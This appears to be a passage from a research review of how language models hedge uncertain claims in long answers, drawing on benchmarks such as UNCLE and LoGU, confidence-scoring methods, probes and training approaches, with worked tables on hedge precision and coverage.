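The other 11 points come from where the models placed their hedges. On average, the open models' precision was 9 points above random placement and the closed models' was 2 points below, mostly because of Claude. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Chat both did better than chance. The groups are small, with four models in one and six in the other, so the difference reflects Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 more than closed models in general.

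### What examples in the prompt changed

The models may have been able to place hedges well but misunderstood the instruction. Yang and colleagues tried three more elaborate prompts on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The first added ten handwritten answers containing hedges. The second paired each of these with a version without hedges. The third had the model write a draft and then revise it, turning uncertain claims into explicit statements of doubt. The false-hedge rates below are again calculated from the published scores. The draft-and-revise prompt has a range because its scores imply a different share of known facts than the other prompts' scores do.

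| Prompt | Llama-3-8B: unknown facts hedged | Llama-3-8B: known facts hedged | Mistral-7B: unknown facts hedged | Mistral-7B: known facts hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1.1% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Ten examples | 12.5% | 4.4% | 7.0% | 4.9% |
| Ten paired examples | 11.4% | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Draft and revise | 12.4% | 13–15% | 8.6% | 8–11% |

Ten examples raised Llama's coverage elevenfold and made its hedges more accurate, with a lift of about 1.7. So Llama had some usable information about which facts it lacked, but the bare instruction had failed to bring it out. Even with the examples, seven out of eight unknown facts carried no hedge. The examples helped Mistral less. Showing only good answers worked better than showing good and bad answers side by side, although the contrast should have made the purpose clearer.

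For Llama, the draft-and-revise prompt produced about as many hedges on unknown facts as the examples did, but the model hedged known facts at least as often as unknown ones. At least in these two small models, asking a model to check its own draft for doubtful claims made it hedge more but did not make it better at choosing which claims to hedge.

The same examples had a much larger effect when the models answered one short question at a time. Llama-3-8B, which hedged only occasionally in long answers, then hedged 86% of the facts it did not know, but also about 77% of those it did. Its lift was just under 1.1. With paired examples, the figures were 92% and about 87%.

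### The same fact in a short and a long answer

If a hedge expressed a lack of knowledge, a model that hedged a fact in one answer should tend to hedge it in another. UNCLE's paired short and long questions can test this. With the plain instruction, Mistral-7B hedged 14.5% of the facts in short answers and about 1.2% in long ones. It hedged 0.2% in both, which is close to the 0.17% expected by chance if the two sets of hedges were unrelated.

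The published percentage has only one decimal place, so a modest link is still possible. The rate for short answers is also uncertain, since calculating from the five scores gives a rate of only about 6% for Mistral. The low rate in long answers is more secure. Yang and colleagues put it at around 1% for both large and small versions of Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2. When answering one fact at a time, Mixtral-8x7B hedged 23% of facts, compared with 14.5% for Mistral-7B, but its long answers still had almost no hedges.

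One plausible reason is that a paragraph about a film or a person has the familiar form of an encyclopedia entry, and encyclopedias rarely hedge running times or birth dates. An answer to a standalone question has no such form. The benchmark does not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the effect of ten examples on Llama's paragraphs.

### Newer models on single questions

The models tested in UNCLE are now old. Newer models have been tested in studies of short answers to single questions, and these answers usually contain one main claim. Such studies can show whether a model hedges more on questions it gets wrong, but not whether it would hedge the right claim within a paragraph.

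Yona and colleagues found in 2024 that models' wording correlated weakly with their confidence. Liu and colleagues extended the comparison in 2025 to a wider range of models, datasets and prompts, and concluded that models "largely fail" to match their words to their uncertainty.

Both studies judged hedges by what they mean to people. But a model might use hedges consistently in its own way, with "perhaps" for high confidence and "I think" for low, and a reader who learned that usage could still tell how confident the model was. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 11 datasets and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the models to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. They measured each model's confidence by repeated sampling, then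 averaged it for each hedge over all the sentences containing that hedge. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

The average confidence that went with each hedge, such as "probably", was fairly stable within one dataset. GPT-5's averages on some questions predicted its confidence in other sentences with the same hedges from that dataset, with a typical error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the hedges it used. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different dataset, the error rose to 0.26. A reader who had learned GPT-5's usage from history questions could be badly wrong about its usage in medicine.

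When GPT-5 hedged, its confidence was also higher on datasets where it was more accurate (correlation 0.63). It therefore used the same word for well-founded statements on easy material and shaky ones on hard material. People also hedge this way, but they usually know whether the material they are reading is easy or hard.

Models also had similar average confidence whichever hedge they used. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the averages for different hedges, divided by their mean, was between 0.08 and 0.29, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.08. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's average confidence was, say, 0.9, the averages for most of its hedges would be within about 0.07 of that, although confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the smallest prediction errors, 0.08 within a dataset and 0.12 across datasets, probably because its confidence was nearly the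 same whichever hedge it used.

The order of the hedges looked more stable across datasets, but much of that stability came from the category without a hedge. With that category included, GPT-5's ranking of hedges by confidence had an average correlation of 0.83 between one dataset and another, and most of the other models scored around 0.7 or higher. When Liu and Cohan left it out, the correlation dropped from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it stayed at 0.78 for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. For most of these models, then, whether a sentence has a hedge is a more dependable signal than which hedge it has. This gives some support to the yes-or-no scoring in UNCLE, which ignores differences between hedges.

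*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It evaluated 80 models on single answers and compared three signals of confidence: the probabilities the model assigned to its words, the number it gave when asked how sure it was, and a judge model's rating of the hedges in its response. The hedge rating was the best calibrated and the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, so wording can hold more information than the other two signals. This does not conflict with the weak results elsewhere, because the hedge rating could beat two poor signals without being a strong one. A judge that grades a whole response by degrees can also pick up more than a count of which answers contain a hedge.

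Some recent systems do not leave the choice of hedges to the language model. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes down what it knows as short notes, and a small trained network decides how confidently to voice each one before a model composes the answer. The network raises the confidence of notes that are useful for the question. A useful note with an even chance of being true gets a confidence of 2/3, while a peripheral one with the same chance gets 0.2. The accuracy of claims under each hedge word would therefore reflect the network and its settings, not how a language model hedges when it chooses the words itself.

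### How a hedge can be informative when most errors have none

The five models that Sadi and colleagues tested in May 2026 hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, with no instruction to hedge. The published percentages allow the underlying counts to be worked out. The models attempted 1,169 answers in all:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 |
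| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 969 |
| Total | 518 | 651 | 1,169 |

Hedges look useful for choosing which answers to check, because hedged answers were more likely to be wrong. Someone with time to check 200 answers would find 128 errors by checking the hedged ones and about 89 by picking at random. Hedges look much less useful for finding most of the errors, since 390 of the 518 (first column) had no hedge. This is because few answers were hedged and errors were common.

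The models hedged too rarely to mark most of their errors. With 200 hedges for 518 errors, perfect placement would have covered 39%. The models covered 25%, well over half of that maximum and much better than GPT-4 did in UNCLE. To mark three quarters of the errors at the same precision, they would have had to hedge about half of all their answers, including a third of the correct ones. Precision would probably fall, though, because a model that hedges more has to start hedging answers it is surer of.

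The figures depend somewhat on what the raters accepted as a hedge. They counted "I think" and "might", but put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements. Some of the 390 errors may therefore have been mildly hedged. Gemma 4 31B left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, and Nemotron 3 Super left 83%.

When a key reference was removed from a question, any answer was in effect a guess. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered, 52% of the answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the full questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers mentioned the missing context or stated which chief, team or place the model had assumed.

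Hedging rose from about 14% of answers to 22% when the reference was missing. It rose more among right answers, from 8% to 16%, than among wrong ones, from 22% to 27%, and the rise among wrong answers could easily be chance. Hedged answers were wrong 1.6 times as often as answers in general on the full questions, but only 1.2 times as often on the incomplete ones. The models seem to have detected a problem with the question and hedged slightly more overall, but their hedges were less helpful for telling correct guesses from incorrect ones.

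## Are the hedges specific, or general caveats?

Hedges can be specific or general. When Yang and colleagues told two small models to express uncertainty in biographies, many of the hedges were broad remarks about a person's early life. After training, the same models more often named the missing fact, such as a date of birth. But even specific hedges carry little information if a model attaches one to nearly every fact.

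### What the hedges in biographies were about

In LoGU, Yang and colleagues drew up eight categories of hedges and had GPT-4o assign each hedge in the biographies to one of them:

- dates and timing
- identity and occupation
- places
- achievements and awards
- involvement in projects or events
- personal life and background
- whether something exists or happened
- everything else

The prompted models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, often wrote sentences like "I have no detailed information about Annabel's early life," while the trained versions more often wrote ones like "I am not sure when Annabel was born." After training, 26% of Mistral's hedges and 39% of Llama's were about dates, and very few were about personal life.

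The instructions may explain part of this difference. The prompt for biographies asked the model to express uncertainty about "any information you are not familiar with" and suggested no wording, but the prompts for the other two question sets offered phrases such as "I am not sure if/whether". The trained models learned from answers in which GPT-4o had rewritten single false claims as sentences like "I am not sure when she was born". A prompted model given the same phrases might also have been more specific.

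The categories also record a hedge's topic, not its breadth. The achievements category includes, for example, doubt about whether Antonio Gasalla received the Premio Regione Piemonte, which is one fact, and doubt about "the awards won by Wilfredo Vargas", which could be many. Dates are a better sign of specificity, because doubt about a date usually concerns a single claim. But the 39% doesn't show whether Llama hedged dates too often or too rarely, since that depends on how many of its errors involved dates.

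### How a true caveat can leave a wrong date unmarked

Suppose the biography of Edda Korvin, the invented chemist, began like this:

> I have no detailed information about Edda Korvin's early life. She was born in 1911 in Graz and took her doctorate at the University of Vienna with a thesis on textile dyes.

The first sentence is true, but the birth year is wrong and has no hedge. Many readers would not connect the caveat to the birth year, because the caveat is about details that the answer leaves out. It may even suggest that the details the answer does give are certain.

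A reader who does apply the caveat to the next sentence has to guess which claims it covers. "Early life" includes the birth year and birthplace, and perhaps the doctorate and thesis. Two of these four claims are wrong. The caveat doesn't cover the third error in the biography, the year of her prize.

Broad hedges therefore do little to reduce the number of errors stated without a hedge. Mistral averaged 27.9 false unhedged claims per biography without an instruction to hedge, 22.3 with the instruction, and 6.5 after training. For Llama, the figures were 20.4, 14.9 and 4.8. Mistral's biographies also became much shorter with training, so more specific hedging accounts for only part of its improvement.

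Yang and colleagues give an example about Aegon the Conqueror, a king in George R. R. Martin's novels. The original answer named the wrong parents, and the trained model replaced that error with a specific hedge, "The identity of his parents remains uncertain." But the trained model also put a specific hedge on a date that Yang and colleagues had marked as correct, placing Aegon's birth in 27 BC, "though I am not sure when exactly this event occurred".

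### What leaving out vague hedges does to the score

LoGU counts a hedge as justified if the model fails a short question about the same fact. This works for a birth date, but a vague hedge about someone's early life would become a question like "What was her early life like?" Almost no short answer would be clearly right, so vague hedges would nearly always look justified. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude them from hedge precision.

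The effect depends on what "exclude" means. Suppose a biography contains five hedges. Two are about facts the model can't reliably get right, one is about a fact it can, and two are vague.

| Treatment of the two vague hedges | Hedge precision |
|---|---|
| Count them as justified | 4/5 = 80% |
| Drop them from the count | 2/3 = 67% |
| Keep them in the total as unjustified | 2/5 = 40% |

The paper's description of the scoring suggests that vague hedges are excluded from the count. But under its definition of hedge precision, a good hedge should be specific, so vague ones may instead count as failures. If they do, at most 23% of the prompted Mistral's hedges in biographies were vague, because its precision was 77%. GPT-4o's filter may also have missed some vague hedges. Yang and colleagues write that prompted models expressed "true uncertainty" broadly, which suggests that some broad hedges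 counted as justified.

The prompted Mistral's precision of 77% is close to the trained version's 81%, but the prompted model left more than three times as many false claims unhedged. If the scorer drops vague hedges, precision covers only specific ones, so it doesn't measure how often a model wrote a vague caveat where a specific one would have helped.

### When a model hedges nearly everything

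In UNCLE's short answers, each question asks for one fact, so even a vague "I'm not sure" has an obvious target. When Yang and colleagues used the prompt with ten pairs of hedged and unhedged answers, Llama-3-8B hedged 92.1% of the facts it did not know, more than with any other prompt or training method in the study, but also most of the facts it knew. The published scores imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 facts:

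| | Known to the model | Unknown to the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 535 | 355 | 890 |
| Not hedged | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Total | 615 | 385 | 1,000 |

The model did not know 38.5% of the facts, and its hedge precision (the share of hedged facts it did not know) was 39.8%. A single caveat above all the answers, such as "Any of these may be wrong", would have had a precision of 38.5% and a coverage of 100%. The model's roughly 890 separate hedges were therefore little more informative than one general caveat.

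The answers without a hedge were not especially reliable either. About 69% of them were correct, compared with 63% when the model had only the plain instruction to express uncertainty and hedged very little. A reader who trusted only the unhedged answers would also have lost most of the information.

Llama stated 89.2% of its known facts correctly and without a hedge when given the plain instruction, but only 13.9% when given the paired examples. For every 1,000 facts, the examples led Llama to hedge about 345 more unknown facts, but also to make about 463 fewer correct, unhedged statements of known facts. The share of facts handled properly, which UNCLE calls Expression Accuracy, fell from 55.8% to 44.0%.

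If the preferred answer to every example question contained a hedge, the model may simply have learned to hedge every answer. Example paragraphs can mix hedged and plain claims, so a model that copies them need not hedge everything. With paired examples for paragraphs, Llama hedged about 9% of the facts in its long answers, compared with 89% in its short ones. So it hedged at least 80% of the facts when asked about them alone but left them unhedged, or unmentioned, in a paragraph.

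### The same fact asked alone and in a long answer

Yang and colleagues compared the hedges in short and long answers from six models, including Mistral-7B, using only the plain instruction. The last column below shows how many facts would be hedged in both answers by chance, calculated from each model's overall hedging rates.

| Model | Hedged only when asked alone | Hedged only in the long answer | Hedged in both | Expected in both by chance |
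|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.3% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 21.9% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.53% |
| Qwen2-7B | 12.2% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 1.00% |
| Qwen2-72B | 15.8% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.21% |

In the long answer, a model hedged only 1% to 11% of the facts that it hedged when asked about each one alone.

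The few hedges in long answers were not entirely random, though. The overlap was about twice the chance level for Mixtral-8x7B and nearly three times for Qwen2-72B. For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, it was too small to interpret after rounding. (Mistral-7B's four shares add to only 99.6%, so its chance level could be as high as 0.17%.) Some of the overlap may come from the subject matter. If a model hedges more about astronomical objects than about films, for example, the overlap will exceed chance even if its hedges do not depend on the individual facts.

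As with Mistral-7B, the rates for short answers don't match the benchmark's main scores. They are two to nearly four times what those scores imply, so the sizes are uncertain.

### Disclaimers and where they appear

Researchers have counted general disclaimers mainly in medical answers. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of 35,055 answers about mental-health care, found that 85% advised seeing a professional, while 11% included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. Qwen 3.5 Plus included this disclaimer in 91% of its answers, and 21 other models did so in fewer than 2%.

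The caveats also depended on who was asking. Models received the same cases written as if by a patient, a caregiver or a clinician. They disclaimed their qualifications in 14% of answers to patients and caregivers but in 6% of answers to clinicians. They advised seeing a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers and 66% of answers to clinicians. That second difference is reasonable, because advising a clinician to consult a professional is often pointless. But a model is no better qualified when it talks to a clinician, so the disclaimer seems to depend more on the audience than on the reliability of the answer.

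The count also depends on the definition of a disclaimer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) recorded whether each answer contained a phrase such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" and excluded advice to see a doctor. Under that rule, most of the caveats in the mental-health audit would not count. Neither approach links the disclaimer to a particular claim, so the counts can't show whether the answer also marked its doubtful parts.

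Some safety tests reward general caveats. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, accepts medical, legal, financial and electoral advice if the answer warns that it may be unreliable and recommends a qualified professional. The warning may appear anywhere in the answer. A developer could meet this requirement with a stock sentence, even if the model could not identify which part of its advice was doubtful.

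There seems to be no published count of where hedges occur within long answers. Such a count would be useful because errors are not evenly spread. Min and colleagues found more of them near the end of biographies written by ChatGPT, and *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) also reports lower accuracy in later sentences, including for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. If most hedges came in the opening lines, they would miss the part of the answer that needs them most. But position alone would not show whether hedges are specific, since a disclaimer in the last sentence is close to many of the errors without identifying any of them. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that earlier work does not distinguish "performed hesitancy" from wording that marks real doubt.

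### The case for general caveats

General caveats are easy to produce because one sentence can cover a whole answer without the model assessing each claim. Measuring confidence claim by claim can take a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues, for example, sampled 20 extra answers for each original. Yang and colleagues object to such methods because of the computation they require and instead train the model to hedge as it writes, but that training also takes data and computing time.

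A general caveat also covers errors that the model cannot locate, such as the one it consistently makes about Korvin's doctorate. The model could still have learned that its biographies of obscure scientists usually contain mistakes. In that case, "About three in ten details in answers like this are wrong" would be an honest warning, and more useful than "Some details may be inaccurate".

Sometimes the doubt is about the whole answer. In one of LoGU's example hedges, it is uncertain "whether Chief Jones is a real person". If Jones does not exist, every other claim in the biography fails. The whole biography is also in doubt if the model may have confused two people with the same name. One sentence at the start would explain this better than putting "probably" on each claim, which would hide that the claims all depend on the same doubt.

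General and specific hedges can also work together. Version C of the Korvin biography hedged three claims and left seven unhedged, one of which was wrong. Readers might assume the unhedged claims were all reliable. A closing line such as "I am least sure of the details marked above, but others may be wrong too" would correct that impression without weakening the three specific hedges.

General caveats are weak because they rarely change from one answer to the next. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes that most providers rely on warnings about inaccurate answers, and predicts that users will click them away like cookie banners. A caveat would be more informative if it appeared mainly on unreliable answers. For example, ChatGPT's 2023 biographies were far less accurate for obscure people than for famous ones. A warning on only the biographies of obscure people would have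 shown readers which ones to check, although they would still have had to find the errors themselves.

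## Can a model tell which of its own claims are doubtful?

Models can partly tell which of their claims are doubtful. In biographies by two small models from 2024, the best methods gave a right claim higher confidence than a wrong one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using these scores to remove the errors would also remove many true claims. But the hedges that models wrote in UNCLE barely beat guessing, so models' wording leaves out some of what they could report about their own errors.

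### Scoring a single claim

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The confidence score that takes the least computation for "Graz" in the Korvin biography is therefore the probability of the tokens that spell it. But that probability can be low for reasons unrelated to the facts. After "She was born in", the model may split the probability between a place and a year, even if it gives little probability to any other place or any other year.

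Sampling gets around this by comparing meanings. Suppose the model answers "Where was Edda Korvin born?" 20 times, with 11 answers for Graz, six for Vienna and three for Linz. Semantic entropy, a common measure, groups the answers by meaning and adds up −p ln p over the groups, where p is each group's share. The result here is 0.97, compared with 0 if all 20 answers agreed. The measure depends only on the spread of the answers, so it would still be 0.97 if the biography had said Linz.

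*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of applying such measures to single claims. The simplest treats the claim as a reply to the original request, such as "Tell me about Edda Korvin". A better way is to have a model write a question that the claim answers. Results were generally best when the model also answered that question afresh. If the new answer disagrees with the claim, the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty, which solves the problem with Linz. Averaging over five questions per claim usually helped too.

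Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is of a claim on a scale from 0 to 100. In a variant called P(True), they ask the model whether the claim is true and use the probability it assigns to the word "True".

### How well the scores work on biographies

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on trivia questions and on the claims in biographies. The table gives the AUROC for four of them. LARS is a small network that learns from labelled answers how to combine token probabilities.

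| Method | Llama-3-8B, trivia | Llama-3-8B, biographies | GPT-4o-mini, trivia | GPT-4o-mini, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| LARS | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

All four did worse on biographies, and LARS lost its large lead. Yona and colleagues (2026) cite this comparison when they write that GPT-4o-mini "reaches only 0.68–0.72" on biographies. That range fairly describes the three best of the 12 methods that Kang and colleagues tried on this model, but the other nine scored slightly lower, between 0.635 and 0.671.

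Using a score to place hedges also requires a cut-off. Bakman and colleagues set cut-offs on one set of trivia questions, aiming to catch a given share of the errors, and tested them on another set. With Llama-3-8B's stated confidence, the share of errors caught missed the target by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for semantic entropy. When they set the cut-offs on maths problems instead, the gaps grew to 28 and 7 points. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number may therefore be the best way to rank the claims in a biography but a poor basis for a fixed rule such as "hedge everything below 80".

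In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested token probabilities on HalluEntity, their dataset of 157 ChatGPT biographies divided into 18,785 short units, such as a name, a date or a single word. Of these units, 15% are wrong. With Llama-3-8B, plain token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.57, while the best of five scores, Focus, reached 0.78. Focus ignores words such as "is" and "to", adjusts for how common a word is, and treats a word as more doubtful when earlier words were doubtful.

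The 0.78 probably overstates how well Focus identifies false facts. Words like "he" and "on" count as correct units, so a method can raise its score just by not flagging them, and Focus wrongly flagged many names. At its best setting, it flagged 66% of the wrong units, and 38% of its flags were right, about 2.5 times the rate expected from flagging at random. The probabilities also came from 17 other models reading ChatGPT's text, so they measure how likely those models find a passage, which may differ from ChatGPT's own uncertainty.

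Confidence scores can be right on average but wrong for particular groups of people. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2025) examined biographies written by Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct. The raw scores were poorly calibrated. Standard corrections fixed this over the whole dataset but not within subgroups, such as biographies of women. For example, claims marked "70% likely" might be right 80% of the time for men and 60% for women. With equal numbers of claims about each, 70% would be right overall, but the score would be too low for men and too high for women. Corrections that took subgroups into account reduced the errors within them.

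### Telling claims apart within one answer

Bakman and colleagues pooled the claims from 50 biographies, as is common, before measuring how well confidence scores separated true claims from false ones. When claims are pooled, a score can do well by being higher for every claim about a famous politician than for any claim about Edda Korvin, even if it doesn't separate true from false within either biography. Such a score would help a developer decide which biography needs a general caveat, but not where to put the hedges inside it.

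Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, also measured how well confidence separates right items from wrong ones within an answer. Their benchmark, SALT, uses long tasks with exactly one right answer, such as multiplying matrices or writing out the complement of a DNA strand, so a program can mark every item. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. For many models, the AUROC for individual items within a single answer was between 0.45 and 0.7. In pooled comparisons, confidence ranked whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix, significantly better than single items, so a user might learn which row to recheck but not which number in it.

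Amit and colleagues compared versions of the same model with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning improved the answers but made the errors harder to find. It raised accuracy by 78% in relative terms and lowered AUROC by 23%. Calibration improved by 61%, but they attribute this to the higher accuracy. A model that is nearly always confident becomes better calibrated just by being right more often.

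In SALT, token probabilities worked better than stated confidence, the reverse of the result for biographies. One reason may be that a number in a matrix has only one correct form, so alternative wordings don't lower its probability. The tasks also test computation more than memory, so SALT's figures are a reason to be cautious about pooled results but can't be used as an estimate for biographies.

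### Why errors gather later in a text

Errors are more common late in a biography and late in a sentence. In HalluEntity, the error rate was 9% for the first six words of a sentence, 25% in the middle and 36% for the last six words. Sentences often open with something familiar, such as the person's name, and end with a new detail.

Yeh and colleagues found that models' token probabilities rose as a sentence went on, so error detection based on unadjusted probabilities missed more of the errors near the end. A hedging rule based on these probabilities would tend to put hedges too early in the sentence.

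Earlier errors also lead to later ones. In SALT, when 15% of the items so far were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. Some of this may come from the scoring, which compares items by position, so one skipped item can make all the later ones count as wrong. Amit and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with the DNA task. They changed letters in a model's unfinished answer from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, and had the model write the next letter again. The correct next letter did not depend on the changed ones, but the model still did worse after wrong letters. Adding errors lowered accuracy more than removing them raised it.

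The share of errors in the whole answer so far affected accuracy about twice as much as the share in the last ten items. Length itself also lowered accuracy, but 95% of that effect had appeared after about 67 items.

Something similar could happen in a biography. After wrongly writing that Korvin studied in Vienna, a model might add a Viennese supervisor, and the error would make the invented name look likely. Asking about the supervisor separately keeps the error out of the prompt, as long as the question doesn't mention Vienna.

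### Yona and colleagues' argument

Yona and colleagues argue that models can't tell their errors from their correct answers well enough to remove the errors without also losing many correct answers. They put the usual AUROC on factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. In the simulation described earlier, with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss would still be about 28%, and it would drop below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

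The 5% target measures wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model no longer answers, so about 12% of the remaining answers would still be wrong. Under the simulation's settings, a model that gives only answers with a raw confidence score above t keeps a share 1 − t^1.8 of its right answers and (1 − t)^1.3 of its wrong ones. For only 5% of the remaining answers to be wrong, t must be about 0.985, and the model then loses 97% of its right answers.

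The same signal is more useful for hedging, because a hedge keeps the claim in the text. If the model instead hedges everything below t, the formulas give these results:

| Threshold t | Right claims hedged | Wrong claims hedged | Hedge precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 10% | 35% | 54% | 2.1 |
| 0.46 | 25% | 55% | 42% | 1.7 |
| 0.71 | 54% | 80% | 33% | 1.3 |

The last row is the 5% target from the simulation, which had a slightly different loss of 52%, probably because of random variation and a calibration step. Hedging that much leaves a reader with little guidance. A weak signal can still support a few useful hedges, because hedging only the least confident claims catches about a third of the errors, and more than half of those hedges are on errors.

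Yona and colleagues consider it feasible for a model to report its own uncertainty, because the information is all inside the model. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) supports this, reporting that a simple classifier can predict semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, from a model's internal activations without sampling multiple answers. Yona and colleagues limit their argument to single factual questions and set long answers aside, although they say hedges are useful for flagging a specific date as uncertain.

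### The problem of confident errors

Yona and colleagues accept that a model that reported its uncertainty perfectly would still not hedge errors it was confident about. Korvin's Vienna doctorate is one such error. Reliable hedges could even make matters worse, since readers who learn to trust them may stop checking claims without one.

Some of these errors may be detectable, however. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations as it writes. The probes learned to predict whether names, dates, citations and similar details were supported, using labels that Claude 4 Sonnet produced by searching the web. In long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and one that also adjusted the model slightly reached 0.90, compared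 with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

When each method was allowed to wrongly flag 10% of the correct details, the better probe caught 72% of the wrong ones, compared with 39% for semantic entropy. The probe therefore detected many errors that caused little disagreement between samples. Hedges that perfectly matched sample agreement would miss those errors.

There are reasons to discount the probes' lead. Claude's labels were imperfect. In a test with planted errors, it found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The same process labelled the training and test data, so the probes may have learned some of its biases. The probes also worked almost as well on text by other models, with AUROC usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. This suggests they may partly detect the kinds of detail that models tend to invent, as well as any doubt specific to the model that wrote the text. A warning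 based on those kinds of detail would still help readers, but it would not report the model's own uncertainty.

Yona and colleagues doubt that probes for truth work well outside the data used to train them. The probes in this study did carry over to medical questions, where the better one scored 0.91. But when Obeso and colleagues had models withhold answers that a probe flagged, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. This is consistent with what Yona and colleagues say about deleting claims. For hedging, though, a developer who wants to protect readers has good reason to use any available sign of error, not just disagreement between samples.

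### A missing signal or an unused one

A hedge can be missing because the model has no sign that the claim is doubtful. This may be true of the doctorate, since the model answers "Vienna" 20 times out of 20. But suppose it gives 1958 as the year of Korvin's prize in only 8 of 20 tries. The varying answers are a sign of doubt, yet version C of the biography states the year without a hedge.

Much of the poor result in UNCLE seems to come from models not using the signals of uncertainty they have. In Obeso and colleagues' test, token probabilities flagged 36% of the wrong details in Llama-3.1-8B's long answers and 10% of the right ones. In UNCLE, the closely related Llama-3-8B hedged only 1.1% of the facts it didn't know. The two studies used different questions and definitions of error, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Llama-3-8B also improved when the prompt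 included ten examples, which suggests that it had signals it wasn't using.

Tu and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked models to judge claims from their own long answers. The models rejected some of the false claims, but they also failed to recognise some true ones as correct, so their judgement was far from reliable.

Part of the cause may be the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that models start out with well-calibrated internal signals and become overconfident during this training. If so, further training might bring some of the signal back into the wording, but it could not supply a signal that the model lacks. Even if Llama-3.1-8B had hedged every detail that its token probabilities flagged at that 10% setting, nearly two thirds of the wrong details would have had no hedge.

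## Can training put the hedges on the right claims?

Training can put many more hedges on doubtful claims, but it also puts some on sound ones. In the most direct test, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on long answers that hedged false claims. On the UNCLE benchmark, the trained model hedged 41% of the facts it didn't know, up from 1%, but it also hedged about 17% of the facts it knew, up from 1%. Researchers have since trained models to attach a numerical score to each sentence or claim, which gives a finer signal than the presence or absence of a hedge. Most of these methods train the score to match whether the claim is true, though a few train it to match the model's own confidence.

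### Rewarding text that helps a reader forecast

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to write paragraphs that give a suitable level of confidence for each claim. Their method has four steps:

1. They turn a trivia question into a request for a paragraph on the same subject.
2. The untrained model writes several paragraphs, and Claude 2 merges them into one. If 90% of the paragraphs name the same rock band, the merged text gives that band a 90% chance.
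3. They fine-tune the model on the merged texts, so that it learns to write such a text in one go.
4. The model writes new paragraphs. A reader, itself a language model, uses each one to forecast the answer to the trivia question, and the model receives a reward that depends on the forecast.

The first three steps teach the model to report its own confidence, since the percentages come from agreement among its samples. The fourth step brings in the truth. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer:

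reward = ln(probability of the correct answer).

This rule favours honest percentages. Suppose that on questions of a certain kind, the model's first guess is right 60% of the time and its second guess is right 40% of the time. If its wording leads the reader to give the first guess 60%, the average reward is −0.67. At 90% the average falls to −0.98, and at 99% to −1.85, because in the 40% of cases where the second guess is right, the forecast gave the correct answer only 1%. Too much caution also lowers the average, to −0.69 at 50%.

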